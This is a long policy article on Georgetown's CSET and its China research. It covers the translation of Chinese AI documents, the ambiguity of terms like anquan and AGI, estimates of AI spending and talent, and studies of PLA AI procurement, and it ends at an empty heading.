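# Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) on China's AI ambitions: its translations, its findings and their use in Washington

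## What is CSET, and how does it translate Chinese AI policy?

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) is a policy research center in Georgetown University's School of Foreign Service in Washington. It studies how artificial intelligence and other new technologies affect national security, and much of its work concerns China. Since its founding in 2019, it has translated Chinese technology policy into English and published studies of China's AI spending, research and military buying. This work relies on open-source material, meaning publicly available documents.

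CSET's first director was Jason Matheny. According to the Longterm Wiki, he had run IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, from 2015 to 2018. He took White House posts in 2021. Dewey Murdick then led the center until Helen Toner, who had worked on CSET's strategy from the start, replaced him on September 2, 2025 (*Helen Toner Named Interim Executive Director*). Toner had lived in Beijing and studied the Chinese AI industry there. She was still interim director when she testified to a Senate committee in April 2026, but CSET's *Helen Toner* page now gives her title as Executive Director.

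Two groups at CSET share the China work. Analysts write most of the reports. Their new head, Cara LaPointe, came from the US Navy Department in early 2026 (HSToday, *Cara LaPointe Takes on Director of Analysis Role*). The translators are grouped with the data scientists. The groups' work overlaps somewhat, as the translation manager, Ben Murphy, also co-wrote CSET's 2021 study of Chinese military AI contracts.

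Western analysts disagree about how to assess China's AI effort. Skeptics hold that Western accounts overstate China's AI capability, its unity of purpose or its intent to race the United States. Graham Webster, editor of Stanford's DigiChina project on Chinese technology policy, is skeptical about intent. In *Unpacking China's Global AI Governance Plan*, an interview with Hendrix (2025), Webster said that people in Chinese AI know US chip policy aims to hold them back, but that competition is not "the centerpiece" of their thinking. He said AI events in China have more talk of factories and power grids than of superintelligence. Threat assessors hold that China's AI effort is a serious and underrated danger to US security. Just Security quotes one of them, Dmitri Alperovitch, co-founder of the security company CrowdStrike, as attributing part of the rapid progress of Chinese models to theft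 from American ones. The two positions partly overlap. Webster rates the leading Chinese models highly, and Alperovitch's charge, if it is right, means that Chinese labs rely on American work, which a skeptic about capability could cite. Much of the disagreement is about Beijing's intentions. Beijing's own documents are evidence on that, but most people in Washington can't read them in Chinese.

### The translation program

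Murphy runs the program. He spent 14 years at the CIA, where his jobs included linguist, analyst, editor and translation manager, according to CSET's *Ben Murphy* page. A contractor, Etcetera Language Group, now translates many of the longer documents, and Murphy edits them.

Each translation opens with a short English summary, followed by the title in both languages, the issuing bodies, the dates, and links to the Chinese source and an archived copy. The archived copy lets readers check the wording even if the original page disappears. Footnotes explain terms, point to related translations and sometimes justify a word choice.

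It is less clear how CSET picks its documents. Anyone can request a translation through a public form. CSET also groups its output by theme in Translation Snapshots, short posts with a few lines on each translation. In the Snapshot it published on December 19, CSET (2025) covers what it calls the "most noteworthy" translations of Chinese generative AI standards but does not explain what makes them noteworthy. The full catalog includes five-year plans and the sector plans under them, technical standards, draft rules, government budgets, talent programs and think-tank white papers.

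A recent example is CSET's translation of the *"AI + Education" Action Plan* (2026), which five Chinese government bodies issued in April. By 2030 they want AI teaching at every stage of schooling. They also want software that grades essays, analyzes how teachers teach and predicts which skills the economy will need. The plan mentions a "Double Thousand" Program without explaining it, so CSET adds a footnote saying that the program, launched in March 2025, aims for 1,000 or more "micro-majors" and as many vocational courses. Another footnote covers *qiangguo*, literally "strong nation", which CSET translates as "powerhouse" and others sometimes translate as "superpower". Without it, an English reader would not know that CSET had chosen "education powerhouse", which sounds like a slogan for better schools, over "education superpower", which sounds like a bid for dominance.

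The notes matter more when the text is meant to have legal force. *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services*, which CSET translated, is a draft regulation under which companies, universities and other AI developers would have to set up an ethics review committee or hire one from outside. It applies to work "within the People's Republic of China", a phrase that, according to the note, excludes Hong Kong, Macao and Taiwan in the original Chinese, though Beijing regards them as part of China. The draft also invites "social organizations" to help write ethics standards. These organizations must register with the state, and a Party or government body oversees each of them, so they are not independent charities in the Western sense.

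CSET can translate short texts quickly. In July 2026 US officials accused the Chinese company Moonshot AI of building its Kimi K3 model by distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. According to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026), the US administration considered small-scale or authorized distillation normal, but industrial-scale copying through fraudulent accounts theft. China's Ministry of Commerce replied on July 27, and Murphy translated the reply himself the same day, as *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question about the United States* (2026).

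The ministry said that the accusations lacked evidence and that many American companies had distilled Chinese models. In its summary, CSET writes that the ministry "flatly" rejects the notion that Chinese companies distilled from US models. That is slightly stronger than the original statement, in which the ministry criticizes the evidence and the motive but never says outright that no Chinese company did it. The ministry also published its own English version, which uses "AI hegemonism", a stock term in Chinese diplomacy, where CSET uses "hegemonic behavior in the AI sphere". That difference matters little. The summary is the bigger risk because it is the part a busy official will read. The dispute continued after July, and Associated Press (2026) reported another Chinese rejection in September, after three US security agencies named Moonshot and three other Chinese developers in a joint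 advisory.

DigiChina, a similar project, also began by translating policy documents, but Webster says translation has become less important there, and it now focuses more on expert commentary such as *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026). ChinAI, a newsletter by the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, mostly translates what Chinese researchers, journalists and companies write about AI, while CSET concentrates on official texts.

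### "Safety", "security" and "AGI"

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both "safety" and "security", which engineers who work in English treat as separate concepts. Zhao (2026), in *此安全非彼安全* ("Not All *anquan* Is the Same"), borrows a distinction between the harm a system may do to its surroundings (safety) and the harm its surroundings may do to the system (security). Zhao, who works at Wuhan University, wants Chinese engineers to adopt a separate word, *anbao*, for security. One of Zhao's examples is the British government's AI Safety Institute, which became the AI Security Institute in February 2025. In ordinary Chinese usage, "safety" in the old name and "security" in the new one are both translated as *anquan*.

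Translators of Chinese AI policy sometimes have to choose between "safety" and "security." In February 2024, TC260, China's cybersecurity standards committee, issued a technical document for companies that offer generative AI to the public. The official English title on its cover is *Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service* (2024), but CSET called it *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*.

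A reader who sees "security" will expect rules against hackers, data theft and tampering. Digital Policy Alert's *TC260 adopted standard Basic Requirements for Security of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* takes roughly this view of the national standard that grew out of the document, classifying it as "cybersecurity regulation". "Safety" suggests a concern with models that misbehave. To readers who follow the Western debate, it may even suggest that Beijing shares the worry about catastrophic accidents.

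The document itself lists more than 30 risks, including bias, leaks of personal information, copyright infringement, and wrong answers to questions about Chinese history and China's political system. It also requires companies to assess the supply chain for their hardware and software, which is security in the ordinary English sense. CSET explains its choice in a footnote that also gives the official title. It argues that the document is concerned more with accidents and unforeseen problems than with deliberate abuse or sabotage. The choice passes Zhao's test, because a chatbot that criticizes the Communist Party does harm, as Beijing sees it, to the world outside the chatbot.

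But few English readers would guess from "safety" that political speech comes first. Alex Colville of the China Media Project, which studies Chinese media, reviewed the later standard in 2025 and found 31 main risks, with violations of "core socialist values" at the top. Developers must keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and update it monthly. Colville complained that Western researchers and AI developers had begun to see Chinese and Western ideas of AI safety converging, when the two sides were using the same word but had different priorities. There is some evidence of convergence. *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, a 2024 survey of government-linked institutions that do work like that of the British and American AI safety institutes, notes that the February 2024 document encouraged companies to consider long-term risks such as deception and self-improvement. But the document set no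 tests for those risks, and a later draft of the national standard dropped the language. Colville seems right about the parts that companies have to test, and neither English title conveys those priorities.

CSET hasn't been consistent either. In November 2025 it translated a related draft as *Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training and Fine-Tuning Data* (2025), with a note that the rendering of *anquan* varied "at the translator's discretion". Six months later, its translation of the finished national standard, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, cited the final version of the data standard as "Security Specifications". Someone searching by English title could easily take them for two different standards. The footnotes would help, but copies of the translations don't always include them. AGORA, a database of AI governance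 documents, has a copy of CSET's translation under the title *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Technical Documentation)*, with a warning that translators' notes may be missing.

The usual Chinese term for AGI, *tongyong rengong zhineng* (通用人工智能), is similarly ambiguous. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities. *Chinese AISI Counterparts* points out that the Chinese term's most literal translation is "general-purpose AI", which can describe a much less advanced system, such as a chatbot that handles many kinds of task. If a Chinese city promises money for *tongyong rengong zhineng*, translating the term as "AGI" makes the promise look like evidence of a race to match the human mind, when it could be an industrial subsidy for useful models.

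The term alone doesn't show which translation is right, so a translator has to check whether the text discusses human-level ability or only models that work across several industries. In a Snapshot (2023), CSET summarizes a 2021 white paper on trustworthy AI as recommending caution about research on "artificial general intelligence". On that reading, a Chinese ministry's think tank was urging restraint on human-level AI as early as 2021, but one ambiguous phrase is weak evidence for such a large claim. *Chinese AISI Counterparts* comments on its choice of translation where the ambiguity matters and gives both translations in its references. The ambiguity also makes any count of Chinese AGI projects uncertain, including CSET's own.

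### What the translations can mislead about

English readers see only part of Chinese policy, because Beijing decides what to publish and CSET then decides what to translate. Beijing has also tightened foreign access to some Chinese data since 2023. CSET's choices reflect the interests of a Washington research center and the people who send it requests, so a catalog full of documents on chips and AI would be weak evidence of how much attention the Chinese government gives those subjects.

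The documents also differ widely in authority, though they can look alike in English. CSET's *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (2024) has the title and numbered articles of a statute, but its subtitle shows that it is a draft by scholars, with no legal force. Most of the white papers in the 2023 Snapshot come from think tanks under a ministry, but one comes from a private market research firm. The 2025 national standard on generative AI is formally a recommended standard, as the "T" in its number (GB/T 45654) indicates, though regulators can use it as a reference when they judge a company's service. The Tony Blair Institute's *What to Expect From China's New Five-Year Plan* notes that the Chinese word for "plan" in "five-year plan" changed in 2006 from *jihua* to *guihua*, a shift from prescription toward guidance that is lost in the English name.

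What a document orders can also differ from what happens, as CSET acknowledges. It doubts that the stricter parts of the 2025 standard are enforceable, because Chinese AI companies compete so hard and replace their models so quickly. A translated target is good evidence that officials wanted something, or wanted to appear to want it, but weak evidence that they got it.

Omissions are even harder to interpret. Murphy observed in 2025 that recent Chinese plans contain little about acquiring foreign technology. A Snapshot that CSET (2025) published that August broadly supports this, since its education and agriculture plans stress self-sufficiency. But it also includes a 2022 plan for the technology market that proposes new ways to exploit foreign technology through technology transfer and recruitment. A 2016 strategy called for making China more attractive to foreign scientists, according to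 CSET (2022). So the emphasis may well have changed, but that doesn't show that the practice has, because officials who know that foreigners read their plans have a reason to leave the subject out.

The last problem is delay, which varies enormously.

| Document | Public in Chinese | CSET translation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce Ministry statement on distillation | July 27, 2026 | July 27, 2026 | same day |
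| Generative AI requirements (TC260) | February 29, 2024 | April 4, 2024 | 5 weeks |
| 14th Five-Year Plan | March 12, 2021 | May 12, 2021 | 2 months |
| "AI + Education" plan | April 10, 2026 | July 13, 2026 | 3 months |
| Generative AI national standard, final | June 30, 2025 | May 28, 2026 | 11 months |
| Training-data standard, draft | April 3, 2024 | November 7, 2025 | 19 months |
| Notice on AI education in schools | December 2, 2024 | July 28, 2026 | almost 20 months |
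| Made in China 2025 | May 8, 2015 | March 8, 2022 | almost 7 years |

Made in China 2025 is a special case, since the strategy is older than CSET. A better example is the draft standard on training data, which sets out how companies should record, screen and filter the text and images they train models on. China finalized the standard in April 2025, so the draft had been out of date for seven months when CSET's English version appeared in November. CSET could not have translated the final text instead, because as of December 19, 2025 it had not seen a full public copy. It called such delays in releasing new standards "a step backward in transparency" by China's standards body. The main generative AI standard became public two months after its adoption and took effect on November 1, 2025. CSET's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2026) followed almost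 seven months after that.

AI translation can now close much of this gap. Sinocism, a newsletter on Chinese politics, published *China's 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*, a complete bilingual text that the AI agent Claude Cowork translated and formatted. That may be enough for a reader who only needs to know roughly what a plan contains, but anyone whose argument depends on the word "safety" or "AGI" still needs a note on what the Chinese term can mean.

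## What has CSET found about China's AI spending, talent and research goals?

CSET's studies of Chinese AI spending mostly support the skeptics, while its studies of research goals mostly support the threat assessors. Its work on scientific talent can support either side, depending on which risk the reader worries about more.

### Spending

In July 2018 VeraLinn Jamieson, a US Air Force general, said that China had spent $12 billion on AI systems in 2017 and would spend at least $70 billion in 2020. Jamieson did not publish a method for these figures, or say that the money was for research or came from the state. Commentators often treated the $70 billion as a government research budget anyway. An article in The Hill compared it with the roughly $4 billion the Pentagon reportedly planned to spend on AI research in 2020.

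*Chinese Public AI R&D Spending* (Acharya and Arnold, 2019) estimates how much China's government spent on AI research and development in 2018. China publishes no such figure, so Acharya and Arnold started with the Finance Ministry's totals for all research spending and used two well-documented programs to guess how much of that money went to AI.

For basic research, CSET searched the 2018 grants of the National Natural Science Foundation of China, the country's largest funder of such work, for terms like "machine learning" and found 1,268 grants, worth 3.1 percent of the money. In the foundation's own accounts, AI made up 1.2 percent of its main program, or 3.2 percent with automation included. For applied research, CSET read 40 funding calls from the National Key R&D Programs, which described 594 sub-projects. Only 22 clearly involved AI. A broader definition that included robotics and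 "smart" systems raised the number to 85.

The estimate for defense spending was mostly guesswork. The ministry's total for science and technology included $44.8 billion that it did not assign to any purpose. Acharya and Arnold assumed that all of this might be military, that about 60 percent of it was research, and that the armed forces gave AI roughly the same share as civilian agencies did.

| Type of research | Total, 2018 | Assumed AI share | AI spending |
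|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $9.4 billion | 1–3% | $0.09–0.29 billion |
| Applied research and development | $53.9 billion | 3–10% | $1.6–5.4 billion |
| Defense | up to $27 billion | 1–10% | $0.3–2.7 billion |
| All | | | $2.0–8.4 billion |

They had "very low" certainty in the total and asked readers to take only the order of magnitude from it. But they had moderate to high confidence that the true figure was not in the tens of billions, because the inputs would have to be badly wrong to produce a number that large. Even if civilian spending was at the upper end of their estimate, China would have had to spend more than half of its presumed defense research budget on AI to reach $20 billion. The main way the total could still be that high is if China spent money that never appeared in the ministry's accounts.

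The result put China's spending in the same range as the US government's planned spending for 2020, so it is evidence against the claim that Beijing was vastly outspending Washington. It is less informative about whether China was getting good value. Acharya and Arnold thought most of the money went to applied work and little to basic research.

Some of the larger figures came from guidance funds, which are state-backed venture capital funds. A government body puts in some money, invites companies and other investors to add much more, and buys stakes in businesses. Luong, Arnold and Murphy (2021), in *Understanding Chinese Government Guidance Funds*, counted 1,741 of them as of early 2020. Together they aimed to raise 11 trillion yuan ($1.55 trillion) but had raised only 4.76 trillion ($672 billion), or 43 percent.

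The funds' fundraising target is a poor measure of AI spending. Most funds support local industry and infrastructure, they spend their money over as long as ten years, and much of that money is private. The companies that receive it may do little research. Acharya and Arnold had already examined 48 funds that seemed to have some connection to AI, with a combined target of $628 billion. After subtracting money not yet raised, not yet invested or invested in other technologies, they estimated that $2–8 billion went to AI businesses in 2018, and they suspected that the true figure was lower.

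CSET's *Chinese Government Guidance Funds*, a shorter version of the 2021 report, calls the model "no silver bullet" but warns against dismissing it. A fund that wastes much of its capital can still pay for a few successful companies, which matters to threat assessors.

In 2023 CSET studied American investment in Chinese AI companies using Crunchbase, a commercial database of investment deals. Between 2015 and 2021, 167 US investors took part in 401 deals, or 17 percent of all the deals it found. Those deals were worth $40.2 billion, which was 37 percent of everything that Chinese AI companies raised. That total includes money from non-American investors in the same deals, and the data did not show how much each investor put in. Skeptics can cite the study's finding that most of the investors were Chinese. Threat assessors can cite its argument that early investors also bring advice, contacts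 and a reputation that attracts other investors, whose value Crunchbase does not record.

All of these numbers are now out of date. The research estimate covers 2018, before companies began to spend heavily on large models, and private spending has since grown so much that a government research budget is a poor measure of a country's AI effort. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* (2026) puts planned AI investment by big American technology companies at about $650 billion this year, roughly 80 times the top of the 2018 range for the Chinese state. The two figures measure different things, but the comparison shows that a new estimate of Chinese public research spending could do little to settle who is ahead.

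### Talent

CSET's figures on talent are firmer, because universities count their graduates. In August 2021, *China Is Fast Outpacing U.S. STEM PhD Growth*, by Remco Zwetsloot and colleagues, projected that Chinese universities would award more than 77,000 doctorates in science, technology, engineering and mathematics in 2025, compared with about 40,000 from American universities. Without the foreign students in the American total, China would lead by more than three to one. About 45 percent of China's doctorates came from its most elite universities, which is some evidence that quality has not fallen as numbers have grown.

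The projection covers every field from agriculture to physics, so it doesn't forecast the number of AI researchers. It also counts people by where they study, and many Chinese scientists study in the United States. Jack Corrigan and colleagues' 2022 CSET study, *The Long-Term Stay Rates of International STEM PhD Graduates*, looked at foreigners who earned American doctorates between 2000 and 2015. About 90 percent of the Chinese graduates were still living in the United States in February 2017, compared with 77 percent of all foreign graduates.

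The Chinese Talent Program Tracker, which CSET put online in 2020, catalogs programs that the Chinese party-state sponsors to recruit and train scientists, at home and abroad, for civilian and military purposes. The best known is the Thousand Talents Plan, which offered overseas researchers money and posts in China. Some participants could keep their jobs abroad and work in China for part of the year.

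People who want to recruit more Chinese scientists and people who want to screen them more strictly can both use this evidence. Supporters of recruitment can argue that America depends on foreign students for a large share of its doctorates and that nearly all the Chinese ones stay, so turning them away gives China scientists it would otherwise have lost. Supporters of stricter screening can reply that the stay rate doesn't measure what graduates do after staying. Someone who lives in Boston and spends two months a year in a laboratory in Hefei counts as having stayed. Even if most graduates benefit the country, a few could cause harm, and an average can't rule that out.

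But the tracker doesn't measure the harm either. It lists programs without showing how many people joined them, what they passed on or whether any of it was illegal. A university can use it to decide which affiliations to ask about, but not to judge how worried to be about a Chinese applicant who has none. Together, the studies seem to support admitting most Chinese students and asking specific questions about outside jobs and funding, though they don't show how well such questions work.

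The stay rates are also old, covering people who had graduated by 2015, before relations between the two countries worsened. In September 2026 CSET published a study of 550 people who had won leading American-based or international science awards while working in the United States between 2014 and 2024. Nearly half were immigrants, and most of those had first come as students, postdoctoral researchers or visiting scholars. CSET warned that visa suspensions, entry restrictions and proposed limits on work after graduation now threaten those routes. The study covers immigrants in general, so it strengthens the case for recruitment but does not resolve the security question about China.

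### Research goals

William Hannas, CSET's lead analyst, was previously the CIA's senior expert on open-source analysis of China. He and Huey-Meei Chang, CSET's senior specialist in Chinese science and technology, have the most distinctive view at CSET of what China is trying to build. They argue that China wants AGI and is pursuing it by several routes at once. They and their colleagues were already tracking these "paths" in *China's Advanced AI Research* (July 2022), before the release of ChatGPT.

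*Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models* (2025) warns that American companies have bet heavily on large language models (LLMs) and may be slow to switch if these do not lead to AGI. LLMs learn statistical patterns from huge amounts of text. In the paper, Hannas, Chang and colleagues collect statements by leading Chinese scientists who doubt that LLMs are enough. Huang Tiejun, who founded the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, names three routes: models trained on big data, "embodied" models that learn by acting in an environment, and emulation of the brain. Zhu Songchun, who runs another state-backed institute in Beijing, compares progress in Chinese LLMs to climbing Mount Everest when the goal is the moon.

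The quotations show that prominent scientists hold these views, but not how much work follows from them. Zhu founded an institute on the premise that LLMs are a dead end, so he has an interest in saying so. Tang Jie, also a critic, founded Zhipu, a company that builds LLMs, and thinks there is still a long way to go in making them larger. Hannas and colleagues also searched for Chinese research papers on the subject and found 78. They discarded 15 as off topic and picked out 24 that address problems with LLMs. Some of the 24 are about making LLMs work better, such as a paper on more efficient ways to adapt them to new tasks, and are hard to see as an alternative route. There is no matching count for the United States, where many researchers have the same doubts.

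Some of the criticisms are also out of date. Zhu said that LLMs lack mathematical reasoning, which is now one of their strengths. That doesn't prove that LLMs will reach AGI, but it makes China's pursuit of other routes look more like insurance in case LLMs fall short than foresight that they would.

CSET's 2025 studies moved from what scientists say to what governments fund. *Wuhan's AI Development* (Hannas, Chang and Chou, 2025) presented the city as an alternative starting point for AGI, where state-funded institutes use AI in real surroundings. One project, a "social simulator", is meant to help achieve AGI while managing production and social life more efficiently. *China's Embodied AI* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2025) extended the argument to the whole country. Embodied AI means AI in robots, vehicles and other systems that sense and act. In theory, a robot that handles real objects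 gets data that no text contains, can share what it learns with other robots, and is less likely to make things up because physical results expose its errors.

Hannas and Chang argue that the usual choice between applying AI and reaching AGI is a false one. If machines become generally intelligent by working in the world, putting robots in factories serves both goals. Johnson (2025), writing for the Jamestown Foundation, similarly describes breakthroughs and widespread use as two "inseparable" pillars of Beijing's strategy.

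There is good evidence that embodied intelligence has risen in importance. The premier's annual work report named it for the first time in March 2025, and Party leaders listed it among technologies for faster development that October. In 2024, China's National Library of Standards issued a guide that grades embodied systems in five stages, the last of which is AGI. Because the guide is about embodied systems, "AGI" can't easily mean a useful chatbot there.

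Other documents fit the view that China's government mainly wants a robot industry. The city of Beijing's February 2025 plan calls for about 10,000 robots and an industrial cluster worth 100 billion yuan ($13.8 billion). Academic research looks small by comparison. The 12 institutions with the most papers on embodied AI produced at most 199 between them from January 2022 to September 2025, while one district of Beijing had 297 companies in the field. Hannas and colleagues concede that the work may only produce better robots, and that embodiment does not automatically lead to AGI.

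Several analysts outside CSET prefer this simpler explanation. An article in The Wire China argues that most of Beijing's influential advisers don't think AGI is close, and that China's leaders have not made it a national target. *Embodied AI* (Singer and Zvenyhorodskyi, 2025), a Carnegie Endowment study, connects the robots to a sluggish economy and an aging population, and says only that they could "in theory" put China ahead in a race to AGI. *Embodied AI* (2026), from MERICS, a German institute that studies China, also finds that the core policies aim to spread AI through society. It adds that China's humanoid robots depend on chips and software from the American company Nvidia, which is a weakness in any plan to reach AGI this way.

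Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution offered a reason for Beijing's priorities when he told a House committee in April 2026 that the United States would have the decisive advantage if everything came down to compute and a race to AGI. A country with fewer advanced chips does better to compete on cost, efficiency and adoption. On this account, Chinese companies may still be interested in AGI but are competing where they can win, and they might change course if they had more chips.

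The two camps often read the same policy differently. For Johnson, the "AI+" plan of August 2025 wrote targets linked to AGI into China's program of modernization. In ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question*, a debate about whether China is racing to AGI, "AI+" means "AI + literally anything but AGI", such as rice cookers and karaoke machines. (The joke was about the version in the March 2025 work report, so the August plan doesn't refute it.)

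Part of this disagreement is about the Chinese term for AGI, which can also mean "general-purpose AI". Hannas and Chang reject the second reading in Kuo's interview for The Diplomat, *Chinese Artificial General Intelligence* (2025). They say that their team has studied thousands of Chinese AI documents and that Chinese writers use the term interchangeably with "AGI", which they often put in parentheses after the Chinese. That is persuasive for research papers, whose authors know the English literature, but less so for industrial policy. One document that Hannas and Chang rely on, a May 2023 notice from Beijing's city government, refers to "large models and other general artificial intelligence technology systems". On its face, this counts the large models of 2023 as "general", and nobody thinks they had the full range of human abilities.

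The five-year plan that China adopted in March 2026 mentions AGI, which makes it harder to say that the leadership has no interest in it. But the government could mention AGI in a long plan while budgeting little for it and expecting it to be far off. Hannas and Chang have made a good case that many of China's leading scientists want AGI and that the state pays for more than one approach to it. They have not shown that most of the money is for AGI rather than growth and automation. Evidence on how the state divides its funds between general research and ordinary robotics would help most, but none of these studies provides it.

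### How far behind is China?

A different view came from the CSET side in June 2023, when Helen Toner, Jenny Xiao and Jeffrey Ding published "The Illusion of China's AI Prowess" in Foreign Affairs. They argued that Chinese LLMs were years behind American ones, that Chinese developers depended on foreign research and chips, and that censorship held them back further. They wanted to answer the common objection that any regulation of American AI companies would let China win. In their view, China was far enough behind that the United States could adopt some rules without losing its lead.

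The first claim is now out of date. In early 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that, according to Hannas and colleagues, caused AI watchers everywhere "to reassess China's standing". By 2026 estimates of the gap were in months. The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model* gives a range of three to six months and cites an estimate of about seven from the research group Epoch AI. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*, an interview from July 2026, the analyst Chris McGuire calls Moonshot's Kimi K3 probably the most capable Chinese model and the best model anywhere whose weights anyone can download. Moonshot claimed that it was comparable to the best American models, such as Claude Fable, but McGuire disputes this, citing a joint US and British government assessment.

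The point about chips has held up better. According to Brookings, Chinese labs work so hard on efficiency "largely out of necessity", and they distill stronger models to make up for a lack of compute. A lag of a few months may also be larger than it sounds when models improve this quickly. Skeptics can still cite the article on China's dependence, but no longer on the size of China's lag.

The argument about regulation depends only partly on the size of the lead. A lead of several years would leave room for rules that slow companies down by a few months, while a lead of several months might not. But many rules would delay them by much less, and, as Toner and colleagues pointed out, China's own rules burden Chinese developers whatever the size of the gap. How much a smaller lead should worry Washington also depends on how valuable the lead is.

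Andrew Lohn's *Artificial Intelligence in Competition* (CSET, September 2026) argues that winning an AI race guarantees no economic, social or military benefit. A country has to develop the technology and put it to use, gain a specific advantage from it, and then turn that advantage into something it wants, such as profit or victory in a war, while its rival tries to prevent this. Any of these steps can fail, for example if an army with better AI runs out of ammunition.

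Lohn examines eight types of competitive advantage, with examples from chess, athletics, finance and cybersecurity. He expects AI to be decisive in some cases and to make little difference or even do harm in others. He argues that policymakers therefore need a "theory of victory", an account of how an advantage leads to success against an opponent who responds. Of the six kinds he describes, the United States has mostly relied on dominance, which means being strong enough to impose its will, and denial, which includes export controls. Another is cooperation, where both sides gain. Lohn warns that a lead in AI may be too small and too brief to be decisive in many uses. That would apply to an American lead of a few months now and to a Chinese one later.

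## What do CSET's studies of Chinese military documents show?

Xi Jinping has urged the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, to speed up "intelligentization", the PLA's word for adopting AI and related technologies for future wars. Under a policy called military-civil fusion, Beijing also wants civilian companies and universities to supply the defense sector. CSET reads the PLA's published purchasing notices to try to find out how far these efforts have gone.

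A request for proposal (RFP) describes what a buyer wants and invites bids. An award notice names the winning bidder and often gives the contract's value. An RFP is good evidence that some military unit wanted a product, but it doesn't show that anyone could supply it. An award notice shows that the buyer chose a supplier, but not that the supplier delivered or that the product worked. Neither covers classified purchases, which probably include much of what a foreign government would most like to know about.

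### How CSET reads the notices

McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025) describe the current method in *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*. They searched military procurement documents for Chinese keywords such as "neural network", "swarm" and "unmanned". They then classified each notice twice, once by checking the project's title against a second set of keywords and once by having a language model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini, apply a written definition of "AI-related". A person decided when the two results differed. The model also extracted the project title, the winner, the other bidders and the prices, and people checked a sample of its output.

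The broad definition covers hardware that "may" incorporate or enable AI and any collection, processing or labeling of data. It excludes only medical systems. The title keywords include "server", "data", "simulation" and "drone". If a title contains "server" and the model classifies the server as possibly running AI, the purchase enters the dataset without requiring human review. Some of these purchases may therefore involve little AI. McFaul and colleagues describe the model's work as accurate but give no error rate.

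CSET had done this on a smaller scale before. *Harnessed Lightning* (2021) examined about 350 AI-related contracts from 66,000 procurement records published between April and November 2020. It found little sign that the PLA was focusing on lethal autonomous weapons or on automating nuclear launch. That is mildly reassuring, but public notices would be unlikely to reveal a nuclear launch system. *Silicon Twist* (2022) found that American companies had designed most of the AI chips CSET could identify in PLA orders.

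### Who supplies the PLA?

McFaul and colleagues collected 2,857 AI-related award notices from January 2023 to December 2024. They found 1,560 organizations that had won at least one contract and looked more closely at the 338 that had won two or more. They sorted these into state-owned enterprises, research institutions and "nontraditional vendors", meaning companies that do not themselves report state ownership.

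| Type of supplier | Repeat winners | Contracts | Disclosed value | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State-owned enterprises | 40 | about 410 | $242.9 million | $747,340 |
| Research institutions | 55 | 423 | $43.4 million | $161,438 |
| Nontraditional vendors | 243 | 764 | $100.8 million | $170,048 |

(The first two figures for state-owned enterprises are not in the text of the study but follow from its other numbers.)

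Nontraditional vendors make up nearly three-quarters of this group and won almost half of the contracts awarded to repeat winners. But they received only 26 percent of the disclosed money, while state-owned enterprises received 63 percent. The state-owned electronics conglomerate CETC won 90 contracts. Of the 15 organizations with the most contracts, 11 were state-owned enterprises or defense-affiliated research institutions.

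The three-quarters figure also depends on the counting method. McFaul and colleagues credited each subsidiary's contracts to its parent, which reduced the number of repeat winners from 439 to 338. CETC, which has dozens of research institutes and hundreds of commercial subsidiaries, counts once, the same as a small drone company with two contracts. That makes sense for a study of who controls the suppliers, but it makes the state's share look smaller than it is, so the value of the contracts is a better measure of that share.

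"Nontraditional" vendors may still have ties to the state, and McFaul and colleagues expect that many have indirect or hidden ones. Sichuan Tengden, a drone maker in this category, received large investments from two provincial-level governments, and its founder had been a senior engineer at a state aircraft design institute. Even so, Tengden's sale of a complete combat drone, the TB-001, to the PLA Rocket Force was one of the first known exceptions to the PLA's historical practice of buying weapons systems from state-owned enterprises.

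Most of the contracts are small. The 2,090 notices that give a value total $535.5 million, or about $256,000 on average, while China's military spends several hundred billion dollars a year. The total is not an estimate of the PLA's AI spending, because it leaves out classified purchases and notices without prices, and includes some purchases with little AI in them.

The evidence of growth is weaker than it looks. The number of notices from May to December rose by 20 percent, from 1,039 in 2023 to 1,249 in 2024, though McFaul and colleagues give the increase as 16 percent. The disclosed value rose by 12.5 percent, to $183.2 million. The researchers left out January to April because a set of contracts from early 2023 is missing, but more than a third of all the disclosed money falls in those months. Their caution that they cannot draw definitive conclusions from these trends is more reliable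 than their statement a page later that the PLA "significantly expanded" its AI purchases.

They also found that all three types of supplier won a little over 60 percent of the contracts they bid for, and took this as a challenge to the idea that state-owned enterprises face little competition. As they point out, though, the notices name only the three most competitive bidders. They also calculated these rates only for organizations that had already won at least twice. This leaves out a start-up that bid ten times and never won, so the rates provide little evidence of how hard it is for a newcomer to get in.

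CSET lists 51 universities that won at least two contracts. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank that rates Chinese universities by the risk their defense ties pose, had rated 29 of them as high or very high risk and 14 as medium or low, and had not listed the other eight. East China Normal University, rated low, won five contracts, including one for software to help unmanned platforms navigate. An American university that avoided only institutions rated high or very high risk would fail to screen out 22 of the 51.

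McFaul and colleagues write that it is "unclear" whether military-civil fusion is responsible for the role of newer suppliers. In October 2025, however, they published an op-ed in Foreign Policy that called fusion "a reality". The two statements are compatible if "fusion" just means that civilian companies sell to the PLA, which they clearly do. But many readers of the op-ed would take it to mean that Beijing's policy had succeeded, and two years of notices with no earlier baseline can't show that. China's private technology sector grew enormously over the same period, and some of its companies would probably have sold to the military anyway. Newer companies also had a large role before then. *Harnessed Lightning* had already found that most of the PLA's AI equipment suppliers were private companies founded after 2010.

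### What does the PLA ask for?

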